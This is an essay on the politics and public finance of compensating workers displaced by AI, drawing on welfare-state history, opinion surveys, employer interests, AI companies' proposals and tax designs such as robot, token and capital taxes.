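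Sweden's 1913 pension law covered everyone, not just wage earners, because farmers did not want benefits to go only to people in towns. In 1946 parliament chose among several plans for a new pension, the most generous of which paid all old people the same basic sum, whatever their other income. The Conservatives had the most obvious interest in this plan, since many of their voters had savings and would have received little under a means test. The Social Democrats backed it only after settling a serious internal dispute. About ten years later, Denmark's centre-right parties insisted, over the left's objections, on abolishing means tests for pensions.

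Baldwin's critic Sven Olsson replied that every Swedish plan in 1946 gave something to everybody, so the parties were arguing only about means tests. Baldwin answered that the means test decided whether a pension still resembled poor relief. He did not deny that the Social Democrats had enormous influence, but he argued convincingly for the narrower claim that better-off voters helped write reforms for which the left later took credit.

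Groups can also change their minds about pooling risk. In the 1940s, French shopkeepers and craftsmen refused to join the general pension scheme. Their trades then shrank, leaving too few young contributors to pay for their pensions, and sharing a scheme with wage earners became more attractive. Baldwin reports that in the 1960s and 1970s the middle classes in France and Germany pushed for universal pension and health reforms, while the left and the unions resisted them because wage earners would have paid much of the cost.

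Lawyers and accountants who now see unemployment benefits as a cost could change their minds in the same way if AI reduced demand for their work. But they would probably want a scheme that suited them, and they are good at getting what they want from governments. Before the war, Danish public spending earmarked for the working class was seven times that for farmers. By 1963, according to figures Baldwin cites, the ratio had reversed.

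### Does the spread of risk explain generous benefits?

Philipp Rehm, a political scientist at Ohio State University, used this kind of argument to make a prediction about whole countries. His *Social Policy by Popular Demand* (2011) finds that people at higher risk of unemployment are more likely to support unemployment benefits, whatever their income. It also finds that benefits replace a larger share of lost wages in countries where the risk is more evenly spread. Rehm, Hacker and Schlesinger add that support for the welfare state is broader, and opinion less divided, when low incomes and insecure jobs fall on different people.

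Early unemployment insurance sometimes had support beyond workers. Rehm (2016), in *Risk Pools and Social Policy Adoption*, draws on a 1931 American government report on the 18 countries that then had such schemes. In Belgium, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands, employers, workers and the public generally supported them. In Austria and Germany, employers had at first opposed at least parts of the scheme, and in Czechoslovakia nobody was enthusiastic.

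American states are a harder test for the theory, because their unemployment benefits differ about as much as those of rich countries do. In *Is Social Policy ‘Popularly Demanded’?*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin followed the states over time and found that changes in benefit generosity did not track union membership or changes in how risk was spread across occupations. The spread of risk within a state probably changes slowly, and legislators worry that employers will move to a state with lower contributions, so this method could easily miss an effect that takes decades.

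Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin also found that people at higher risk of unemployment participate less in politics. If the people who most need insurance often don't vote, the result depends even more on whether those who do vote feel at risk. Unlike earlier automation, AI threatens many office workers with degrees, who vote more than most people.

Another objection is that the middle class never wanted much of this redistribution. *Christian Democracy and the Political Foundations of Social Solidarity* argues that generous welfare states often help a fairly small group at the majority's expense. Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands could build them after the war because parties there did not compete hard for middle-class votes, and expanding them became harder once they did. The argument does not fit Adenauer's 1957 pension reform well, because he pushed it through in an election year and won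 a majority. It may fit benefits for smaller groups better. Parties compete hard for the middle class today, so if the argument is right, compensation for displaced workers depends more than it used to on middle-class voters wanting it for themselves.

### Fear of AI and what frightened people want

In 2026, the political scientist Juliana Chueri published the first multi-country study of how fear of AI affects people's views on welfare. She used a 2024 survey of more than 27,000 people in 27 countries by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD asked respondents how likely an AI tool such as ChatGPT was to take over their job or job opportunities within five years. About 35% of those who gave an answer thought it likely or very likely. The share was over half in Turkey and South Korea and about a fifth in Austria and Estonia.

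Fear of AI was almost as common among people who had left school early as among people with degrees. Earlier automation mostly threatened workers with low or middling skills, so AI is much closer to the version of the example in which each third of the workforce is at risk. If Rehm's theory is right, support for unemployment benefits should be strong. Chueri estimated support for four policies among people of the same age, sex, education, income and type of contract who differed in whether they feared AI.

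| Policy to introduce or expand | Support among people who fear AI will take their job | Support among people who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | about 60% | about 47% |
| Basic income | about 55% | about 50% |
| Retraining for adults | about 53% | over 60% |
| Unemployment benefits | nearly half | nearly half, but slightly lower |

Fear barely increased support for the policy on the list that most resembles insurance. It increased support most for a robot tax, a levy on machines or software that replace workers. Such a tax may save some jobs, but it does not by itself compensate anyone who loses one. Retraining was less popular among people who might need it than among those who felt safe. Its benefits take time, and people who expect AI to keep improving may reasonably doubt that their next occupation will be safer.

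The result for unemployment benefits is less damaging to Rehm's theory than it looks. Chueri found that frightened people were less keen to expand benefits in countries that spent more on welfare, perhaps because people there already felt insured. Support for robot taxes among frightened people was high regardless of how much their country spent.

Chueri thinks these preferences are the beginning of a conflict over work. One side wants to preserve work as the main way people earn a living, through robot taxes, limits on how firms use AI, or a public job for anyone who wants one. The other wants people to depend less on having a job, through a basic income or unemployment benefits with fewer conditions. People on lower incomes were more likely to support basic income and unemployment benefits, while people on higher incomes preferred retraining. Respondents who thought that many welfare recipients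 did not deserve their benefits supported retraining and robot taxes, but not basic income or unemployment benefits. Support for a robot tax did not depend on income, so the tax is an unusually promising basis for an alliance between classes.

The two sides overlap, since a frightened worker can support both a robot tax and a basic income. *What is Work For?* (2026), a study of British and American workers, finds that most would leave their job if guaranteed their full income. But 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it, and this share was much the same among low, middle and high earners. Workers who valued the work itself typically wanted 80% of their income to leave, compared with 70% for those who worked mainly for the money. The offer was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that for most people the lost income is the larger part of what needs replacing, and that for about a fifth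 no payment would be enough.

Chueri makes no causal claim, because there are no earlier data on support for policies such as robot taxes. Fear of AI may have changed people's views, or people who already supported robot taxes may have been more likely to fear AI. The survey also measured people's expectations, which may have little to do with how AI will affect their jobs.

### Does information about AI change what people ask for?

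Experiments can get closer to cause and effect because researchers randomly assign what people read. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who read nothing beforehand, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Reading a gloomy political statement about AI and automation increased demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while reading an optimistic one reduced it by 2.6 points.

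The statements had less effect on what people were prepared to do. About 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% did so when given the link. Those who had read an optimistic or a balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign than those who had read nothing. Battiston and colleagues think this helps to explain why parties had said so little about AI, since many voters would agree with a politician who raised the subject but few would be enthusiastic.

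Seeing AI do their own work may affect workers more than reading about it, but not in a way that leads to compensation. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched a video of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The video affected their views on taxing automation and regulating AI, but not on ordinary redistribution, which agrees with Chueri's results.

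In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age British adults use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology better, yet they were more supportive of progressive social policy. People can evidently come to support such policy without fearing for their own jobs, though one online experiment cannot show how long the change lasts.

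Voters are also customers, who may benefit if automation lowers prices. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (2024), Magistro, Loewen and colleagues told about 8,000 people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States about a firm that was introducing new technology. Some read only about lost jobs and wages, while others also read about possible new jobs and lower prices. Price had the largest effect on whether people thought the firm's decision was fair, and a price cut of 20% to 50% made them much more likely to accept it. None of this information changed which policies people wanted, and retraining was the most popular in every group.

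A middle-class voter who keeps her job and gets cheaper legal advice may therefore see little wrong with how the price fell. She would probably still support retraining for the lawyers, since she supported it before she heard about the price.

### Blaming trade and immigration

*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that workers who have lost ground attribute their insecurity to trade and immigration more than to automation, which helps parties that promise tariffs and closed borders. Neither policy would restore a job lost to software. Unemployment benefits would help whatever caused the job loss, but workers who think foreigners took their jobs may see little reason to ask for them.

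Yet restrictions on trade and on skilled immigration were the least popular responses in the four-country experiment by Magistro and colleagues. The difference may be that the researchers had told participants that technology was responsible. Dismissed workers usually have to guess why they lost their jobs, and politicians have blamed trade and immigration far more often than technology.

Knowing the true cause could also make people less angry. In a separate study, *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, 6,000 Americans and Canadians compared AI with offshoring (moving work abroad). They liked AI at least as much as offshoring in every combination of job and price changes. American voters have punished governments more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses, but workers displaced by AI may not be able to count on the same resentment.

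So far, AI has not produced an obvious backlash at elections. Antoniades and colleagues find that between 2020 and 2024 the Democrats, who held the presidency, gained more votes in counties where AI-related vacancies grew faster. But those counties gained jobs, so the finding is weak evidence of how people will vote where AI removes jobs. Opinion may also become more partisan. Beliefs about AI's economic effects already tend to follow political divisions in North America, according to a study that Dolan (2026) describes in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. If party loyalty shapes what voters believe AI does to jobs, people facing the same risk could end up on opposite sides.

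### When it becomes clear who loses

Shared fear is politically useful only while people cannot tell who will need the money. In the example, everyone had a reason to vote for the fund because anyone might be the one in ten. If people learned that the one in ten would always be under 26, everyone older would be paying 2 for nothing. *Big Data and the Welfare State*, by Torben Iversen and Rehm, develops this argument for social insurance in general. Poor information used to make people feel that they all faced the same risk, and better information allows those at low risk to see that they don't need to share it with the others.

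The payroll data already give experienced workers some reason to feel safe, since the shortfall in American jobs is among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Manual workers have reason to feel safe too. When the polling firm Change Research asked Americans to describe their views on AI and work in their own words, many recommended learning a trade. One wrote that AI "will never turn a wrench". The idea was about twice as common among Republicans as among Democrats, and most common among people over 50. People who think a displaced analyst should have learned a trade are unlikely to vote to compensate her.

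Other Americans do worry about young workers. In March 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed 6,594 people and found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast. Nearly four in five were concerned that AI would leave fewer jobs for young people starting work, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*. But AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen faster than any other issue over the previous year.

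*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, calls the poll a Democratic campaign tool built on leading questions. People do tend to say yes when asked whether they are concerned about something, so the ranking is probably the better guide. ITIF agrees that the anxiety is real and that governments do a poor job of helping displaced workers back into work.

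Parents are the most likely allies of young graduates. A couple in their fifties with secure jobs may be supporting a son who cannot find one, so they share some of his risk. But their interest fades when he finds any job that pays his rent, and many older voters have no children in his position.

Whether the fear remains shared probably depends most on whether experienced workers expect AI to hurt them after it hurts the graduates. If AI keeps improving as fast as Lifland and colleagues expect, a forty-year-old analyst has good reason to think she is next. If her job still looks safe in two years, she may conclude she never needed the insurance.

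Even if older workers stay afraid, the benefits they want may not help the young. A worker insuring her own salary would choose payments based on past earnings, which a new graduate doesn't have. People who feel safe prefer retraining, which Chueri found was less popular with 18-to-24-year-olds than with any older group. A scheme for people looking for a first job would therefore have the best chance if it were part of the same law that protected older voters, and if it were proposed while those voters still wanted protection. Swedish farmers got into the 1913 pension system in much the same way, by insisting that a law meant for other people include them.

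## When business supports social insurance

Some political scientists argue that certain employers had good reasons to want social insurance, even though employers pay much of its cost, and that reformers knew this. If the political scientists are right, workers displaced by AI might find allies among the companies that build or use it.

### Why an employer might want it

Peter Swenson, a political scientist at Yale, has made this argument about Sweden and the United States. One of his points is that social insurance can reduce the cost advantage of companies that provide no benefits. Suppose a company spends $4 per worker on pensions and its rival spends nothing. If the government charges every employer $3 per worker for a public pension, the first company can cut its own plan by $3. It still pays $4 in total, but the rival now pays $3, so the rival's cost advantage shrinks from $4 to $1.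 Swenson's *Arranged Alliance* presents evidence that New Deal politicians expected business to support their reforms once Congress had passed them. He also argues that large Swedish exporters tacitly allied with the Social Democrats because both wanted to hold down wages in industries sheltered from foreign competition, such as construction.

Isabela Mares, another political scientist, links employers' support for social insurance to their need for skilled workers. Workers may hesitate to spend years learning a trade that few firms use, since a layoff could make that training worthless. Unemployment benefits based on past earnings reduce this risk and let a laid-off machinist wait for another machinist's job instead of taking the first job he finds. In *The Sources of Business Interest in Social Insurance*, Mares (2003) therefore expected large firms with skilled workers to accept insurance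 if employers helped to run it. She expected small firms to worry more about the cost, which they could not easily pass on to customers. Firms whose workers were often injured or unemployed would want every industry in the same fund, so that safer industries helped pay for their workers' benefits.

Evidence from German and French archives mostly supports her argument. German statistics from the late nineteenth century recorded 261 deaths per 100,000 workers in mining and 160 in steel, far more than in textiles or farming. Iron and steel producers supported compulsory accident insurance with similar contributions from all industries, and wanted it to cover farm workers. Cotton manufacturers complained that they would bear an unfair share of the cost. In the 1920s, average unemployment was 10.7% in German metalworking and 0.3% in agriculture, and the main employers' federation asked for the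 "good risks", industries with low unemployment, to join the unemployment scheme. Farmers objected that they already paid their workers through the winter. In France, 20 of 25 chambers of commerce representing small producers opposed the government's social insurance bill.

### Did employers want these laws or settle for them?

Walter Korpi, who developed power resources theory, replied in *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States* (2006) that such evidence shows which version of a law employers preferred, but not that they wanted a law at all. He separates protagonists, who put a reform on the agenda, from consenters, who accept it later, and antagonists, who never do. He points out that Mares herself, in *The Politics of Social Risk*, a study of eight German and French reforms, concluded that employers had not set the agenda, except for German disability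 insurance in the 1880s. French employers, large and small, opposed the compulsory insurance that parliament enacted in 1928, after a period of centre-left government.

Historians have found that big business in Sweden secretly financed the Social Democrats' opponents. From 1933 to 1953, the heads of five multinational companies met as the Directors' Club and tried to organise the government's removal. One of them, Sigfrid Edström, chaired the employers' confederation for most of the club's first decade, and Swenson describes him as someone who built consensus between the classes. The confederation later channelled money from its industrial disputes fund to the Conservative and Liberal parties.

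Electoral losses seem to have contributed at least as much as self-interest, which Baldwin emphasised, to the Swedish Conservatives' support for the 1946 pension reform. They had resisted costly social reforms until they lost almost half their share of the vote between 1930 and 1944.

Korpi is convincing about who started these reforms. Mares's findings still matter once a law is on the way, because employers' preferences can help decide whom it covers. Steel companies that wanted to share their costs were useful allies for anyone who wanted to insure farm workers.

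### The test of 1935

The American Social Security Act is a good test case because historians have so many of the participants' papers. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) distinguishes the instrumental power that businesses get from lobbying and donations from the structural power they get from being free to invest elsewhere. Structural power can frighten a government even if nobody lobbies it.

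Before the Depression, American business had much structural power because the states made most social policy and companies could easily move between them. No state passed unemployment insurance in the 1920s. Laws on industrial accidents spread quickly, but employers wanted those. In a 1910 survey by the National Association of Manufacturers, 95% of respondents favoured automatic compensation, which was more predictable than lawsuits. The Depression wiped out much of the investment that companies could have threatened to withdraw. It also moved decisions to Washington and brought the Democrats to power.

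The archives suggest that few employers wanted the bill. Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, one of the executives who advised the government on it, estimated that only about 5% of employers favoured anything like it. In October 1934 Robert Lund, the chairman of the manufacturers' association, said privately that the executives on another government advisory council almost unanimously opposed unemployment insurance but were inclined to "support something which they themselves don't believe in".

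Groups of employers made three visible attempts to change the bill, and all failed. The most serious was the Clark amendment, which would have exempted companies with their own pension plans. Its supporters listed more than 100 employers who reportedly backed it. The Senate adopted the amendment, but Roosevelt and the House negotiators forced the Senate to drop it. The competitive advantage Swenson describes also applied to few firms. Outside the railways, private pension plans probably covered no more than 5% of workers, and most let the employer withhold the pension at will.

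Domhoff, a sociologist who has also worked in the archives, denies that the business leaders who supported Social Security played a minor role. Researchers with links to the Rockefellers worked on the unemployment provisions, but Hacker and Pierson reply that reformers in Wisconsin had already devised the main feature in 1933. Swenson (2004), in *Varieties of Capitalist Interests*, stresses that New Deal Democrats depended on capitalists for money, so they are unlikely to have simply ignored business. Edwin Witte, who led the drafting, worried that violent opposition from employers would cause trouble later, but in the same statement he judged that Congress would probably pass unemployment insurance "whether a single employer is for it or not".

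Many employers came to accept Social Security after the Act passed. In a 1939 survey of executives, 17% wanted to repeal Social Security and 24% wanted to keep it, while most of the rest wanted changes. By 1950 there was little organised opposition to expanding it. Companies had learned to subtract the public pension from the one they promised their own workers, so a rise in the public benefit saved them money. Business support, which had done little to get the Act passed, therefore helped it survive.

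### What AI companies stand to gain

AI weakens the motive that Mares emphasised. A company that plans to do its accounts with software has little reason to support insurance for people who train as accountants. AI developers need skilled researchers, but most of them earn too much to care about unemployment benefit. A law firm that will need experienced partners in 2040 has a better reason to support juniors, and might welcome a subsidy for training them.

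Sharing costs could still appeal to firms that adopt AI. American states generally charge employers more for unemployment insurance if their former workers have claimed more benefits. Mares's reasoning implies that a bank replacing its back-office staff would prefer a flat rate for all employers, while hospitals and builders would object to paying for the bank's layoffs. But a bank that stops hiring graduates without laying anyone off adds no claims, so it doesn't have this reason to support a fund for them.

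Companies also need customers, and people without wages buy less. But a retailer that saves $40,000 by replacing a clerk might lose only a few hundred dollars of that clerk's spending, while other businesses lose the rest. A law could make all firms contribute to keeping up demand, but each would still gain by getting the others to pay more.

AI developers have a stronger interest in public consent and political stability because they need land, electricity and permits for their data centers. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned billionaires that if they did not support a good version of higher taxes, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". Folsom gave employers a similar warning in the 1930s, telling them that legislation was inevitable. They had reason to believe him because mass movements were demanding far more generous pensions. But AI was a low priority for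 most Americans in early 2026, so the companies have less to fear for now.

### What the companies have proposed

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed the most specific early plan. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he called for an annual tax of 2.5% on the market value of large companies, payable in shares, and on the value of privately held land. He estimated that within a decade the fund could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year.

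On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published 13 pages of recommendations, including a public wealth fund and fast-response safety nets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give all American citizens a stake in AI's growth, and AI companies would provide part of its initial money. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted incentives for firms to keep and retrain workers, and a four-day week without a pay cut. An article in Fortune (2026) links these ideas to Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, who thinks AI could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030.

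The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that OpenAI's paper proposed robot taxes and safety nets that would start automatically. If AI displaced workers rapidly, an automatic trigger would help because they would not have to wait for Congress to pass an emergency law, as they did in 2020. But Altman described the paper as a starting point, and recommending a policy to a government does not oblige OpenAI to pay anything.

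Anthropic published a longer list of policy ideas for further research in October 2025. They ranged from training grants, which could help in almost any scenario, to token taxes and national wealth funds for more severe disruption. In May 2025, Amodei had suggested that about 3% of AI companies' revenue might go to the government for redistribution, and admitted that this was against his economic interest. On revenue of $100 billion, such a tax would raise $3 billion, or $3,000 for each of a million displaced workers. He and his co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though not specifically to people who lose their jobs.

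Microsoft and Google have concentrated on training. In July 2025 Microsoft promised $4 billion in cash and technology over five years to schools, colleges and non-profits, and a month later Google promised $1 billion over three years for American higher education. These programmes may help some workers, but they do not replace lost wages, and they also teach future customers to use the companies' products.

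### What they have paid for in politics

The AI industry's political donations have mostly gone to fights over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the industry, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally with his wife. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own political committees.

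The bills these companies have opposed mainly concern safety. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, and the governor vetoed it. Businesses that use AI have also resisted rules on employment. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to fire workers. The governor vetoed that bill in October 2025.

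None of this shows directly how AI companies would respond to a large tax to compensate displaced workers, because Congress has not come close to passing one. OpenAI's proposal for a wealth fund would be more convincing if its leaders gave comparable sums to candidates who supported it.

Leading the Future also wants a single national standard to replace state AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state rules he considered burdensome. In the 1930s, moving decisions from the states to Washington weakened business because Congress was ready to act. Doing so today would strengthen business if the federal government blocked state rules on AI and jobs without passing its own.

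### Promises and the windfall clause

A promise to share profits is most valuable to the public when it has become expensive to keep. When OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. It abolished the caps in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object. The non-profit received about 26% of the shares, then worth some $130 billion. The non-profit may well be better off if OpenAI grows moderately. But if profits become enormous, the case the cap was meant for, most of the money will now go to other shareholders.

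In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed the windfall clause as a firmer promise. An AI company would sign a contract to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output. Signing early would cost the company little, because profits that large are unlikely, and could earn it goodwill from governments and its staff.

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a 1% threshold would be about $1.2 trillion, several times the largest annual profit any company has made. A company that promised 20% of its profit above that threshold and then earned $2.4 trillion would owe $240 billion, or about $30 for each person in the world.

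Such a high trigger makes the clause poor insurance for displaced workers. Five companies that each earned 0.9% of world output would together make $5.4 trillion and owe nothing. AI could also displace millions of people without making any developer that rich, if competition passed most of the savings on to customers.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts could enforce the clause as a contract. But a company could book its profits in an affiliate that had not signed, or keep reported profits low by spending heavily on computing. Its shareholders could gain hundreds of billions of dollars by getting the terms changed, and few charities or governments could match its legal budget.

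A company that wanted to bind itself to sharing future gains could transfer shares to an independent fund now, while it still needs public goodwill. The fund's trustees would then own part of any windfall without having to sue for it. Workers at other firms would need a law, because a government can collect a tax even if the company no longer supports what it once proposed.

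## Who can be taxed, and whom the state depends on

A law can make companies pay for displacement only if the government can find something to tax. Welfare states have relied heavily on wages, which are easy to tax because employers report them and few workers move abroad to avoid tax. Automation shifts income from wages to profits, which governments tax more lightly and find harder to trace.

Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. Automation then raises output by a quarter and cuts labour's share from 60% to 40%. The table uses the European Union's average tax rates for 2023, which were 37% on labour and 19.6% on capital according to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026).

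| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 125 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 |
| Capital income | 40 | 75 |
| Revenue from wages | 22.2 | 18.5 |
| Revenue from capital | 7.8 | 14.7 |
| Total revenue | 30.0 | 33.2 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 30.0% | 26.6% |

The government collects about 10% more from an economy that has grown by 25%, so it can still afford everything it bought before. But it needs revenue of about 37.5 if pensions and public services are to keep pace with the economy. It could close the gap by raising the tax on capital income to about 25%, or the tax on wages to about 46%. Insurance schemes funded from wages would be worse off than the government as a whole, because revenue from wages falls by a sixth just as more people make claims.

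Bastani and colleagues model this problem for the whole EU. In their main scenario, the share of tasks that machines perform rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 points in public services such as health and education. Output grows by 12%, but the deficit widens by nearly 1% of output, almost entirely because more income is taxed at lower rates. If the government held public services at their current level, the deficit would shrink by 1.5% of output. Services could grow by about 7% without worsening the budget, but the public would want them to grow by about 11%.

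The model assumes that every displaced worker finds other work and that cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. When Bastani and colleagues linked benefits to prices or wages instead, the savings outweighed the extra pressure on the budget. A government can therefore balance its books during automation by letting benefits grow more slowly than the economy.

Taxes on wages can raise less revenue as labour's share of income falls. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate that a government can raise at most (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)) of output from wages, where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how much less people work when taxes take more of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, 33% when it is 40%, and under 10% when it is 10%.

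Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely mainly on a consumption tax, which owners pay when they spend their profits and which does not discourage investment. The United States would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all its present taxes. But an owner who keeps reinvesting pays nothing for years, while a displaced worker living on savings pays at once.

### Transfers that leave everyone better off

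AI also benefits some workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. In its model, nobody becomes unemployed, but as AI becomes cheaper, wages fall for workers whose work it can also do, such as customer service agents and routine coders. The wages of the engineers and researchers who build AI rise faster than output. Wages rise in line with output for doctors, teachers and others who neither build AI nor can be replaced by it.

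Because the economy as a whole grows, a tax on the AI builders can compensate the replaceable workers and still leave the builders better off. The table shows a simple case calculated with Jackson and Kanik's formulas. It leaves out doctors and teachers, makes the other two groups equally large, and assumes that only the builders' labour goes into AI. Everyone earns 100 when firms start to adopt AI, and productivity is measured from that point.

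| AI productivity | Replaceable workers' wage | AI builders' wage | Tax on builders that restores the others to 100 | Tax on builders that makes incomes equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 71 | 141 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 33 | 300 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |

When productivity reaches 4, total earnings have risen from 200 to 250. A 25% tax on the builders raises 50, which brings the replaceable workers back to 100 and leaves the builders with 150. After that, the tax rate needed to prevent losses falls, because the builders' pay grows faster than the others' losses. But a government that wants to share the gains equally has to keep raising the rate.

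The calculation assumes that higher taxes do not make the builders work less or emigrate. The required tax rate also rises with the number of displaced workers per builder, which could be very large in reality. Jackson and Kanik suggest interpreting the tax more broadly to include owners of scarce things that AI needs, such as chips, energy and land.

They also examine what happens if one company controls AI. Its high prices slow displacement but leave less income to share. A tax on its profits alone cannot compensate the first workers to lose, because at the start their losses grow faster than the profits. In one simulation, profits cover the losses only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when adoption began. Governments that plan to compensate people from AI profits would therefore need another source of money for the early years.

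### Basic income, capital and AI software

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes, as its most extreme scenario, AI that can do every essential task. Its framework assumes that production needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. It also assumes that capital is distributed more unequally than skill, and AI more unequally than capital. Workers keep a stable share of income as long as some essential tasks require people. Once none do, AI software becomes abundant and the machines it runs on become the bottleneck, so the owners of those machines eventually receive nearly all income.

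Taxes on wages then raise almost nothing. A basic income still works, but how much it reduces inequality depends on who pays for it. Growiec and colleagues call an equal payment by itself neutral for inequality, because it leaves the gap between incomes unchanged. That is a narrow measure of inequality. If one person has 10 and another has 100, giving each 10 more leaves a gap of 90 but cuts the ratio from 10 to 5.5.

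In all of Growiec and colleagues' scenarios, a tax on capital that pays for a basic income reduces inequality. But owners keep their assets and have good reason to hide them, move them abroad or lobby for a smaller payment. Growiec and colleagues see an advantage in "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a share in the capital itself, so the payments grow with the capital stock. People must not be able to sell their shares, however, or ownership would become concentrated again.

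They find that taxing AI software could reduce inequality more than a general capital tax in the short run, because few people own it. In the long run it would achieve almost nothing, because software's share of income shrinks towards zero. This conclusion depends on separating software from hardware, which is hard in practice. The price of using a model also covers the chips it runs on, so a tax on AI use would fall partly on those chips, the bottleneck that Growiec and colleagues want to tax.

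The framework makes no numerical forecasts and leaves out most of the ways owners might respond, such as investing less. Korinek and Lockwood give more weight to lower investment, so they prefer consumption taxes while people still do most of the consuming. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka give a separate reason to tax AI in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026). They find that taxing it becomes optimal once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

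### Taxes on capital, robots and tokens, and public shareholdings

| Measure | What the government taxes or takes | Main way to avoid it | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax | Profits, dividends and other income from assets | Moving profits or assets abroad | Discourages investment, unless it falls only on unusually high returns |
| Robot tax | Machines that replace workers | Classifying them as ordinary equipment | Slows automation, including useful automation |
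| Token tax | Use of AI models | Under-reporting use, or running a model privately | Makes AI dearer to use |
| Public equity fund | Shares in AI companies | Basing the company abroad | Little if the fund buys its shares; reduces investors' returns if it takes them |

A capital tax need not reduce investment if it falls only on rents, which are returns above the minimum an investor would have accepted. An investor who would have built a data center for a return of 8% and earns 20% would still have built it if the government had taxed the extra 12 points. But tax officials can't observe the 8% minimum, and a high return may be the reward for a risky investment on which most investors lost money. Rents are also the easiest profits to move, because a company can transfer the rights to its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country.

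A robot tax has to define a robot, and it is not obvious why the definition should include a warehouse machine but not a spreadsheet. The best case is for a temporary tax. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Guerreiro and others that justifies the tax while displaced workers cannot move into other occupations. Once they have moved or retired, the tax mainly makes production more expensive.

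A token tax is a tax on the units of text or data that AI models process. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage to the customer's bill. Cloud companies would check the token counts that AI developers report. If a cloud company could not verify a count, it would charge a standard amount for that type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself.

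Irwin and colleagues rate the tax as easy to audit, but they admit that the first two checks are unsolved research problems. A developer can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and outsiders can't see much of a model's reasoning. A company running an open model on its own chips doesn't bill anyone. Irwin and colleagues argue that revenue from a token tax would hold up better than revenue from a tax on computing power, which would fall as models became more efficient. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but the percentage tax they propose would also raise less if prices fell.

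To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only consumers' use of AI, as Korinek and Lockwood also recommend. The tax would do nothing to protect bank clerks' jobs, because a bank that replaced its clerks with software would be exempt. It would also raise little revenue. If households spent 1% of national output on AI services, a 10% tax would raise 0.1% of output, compared with a gap of about 3.5% in the first example.

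A public equity fund captures profits that other taxes miss, because shares in a parent company gain value wherever its subsidiaries book their profits. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the debate, describes Bearer-Friend and Polcz's proposal for a tax that gives the public ownership of generative AI companies. Syed and colleagues would instead ask companies for 1% to 5% of their equity in return for large public grants, computing power or contracts. Because companies could refuse, those that accepted would have less reason to complain than the Swedish firms that fought the wage-earner funds. A government can also buy shares on the market, but it has to find the money first and could lose it.

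### The argument that a state could stop needing its citizens

All of these measures would make governments depend more on AI for income and less on their citizens' work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is dangerous even if no AI system rebels and no politician plans a coup. The paper also covers the economy and culture, but its implications for compensation come mostly from its discussion of states.

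This argument rests on the premise that governments and economies broadly serve people, but not automatically. Earlier transitions make this plausible, since the British political system promptly paid the slave owners but left the weavers without compensation.

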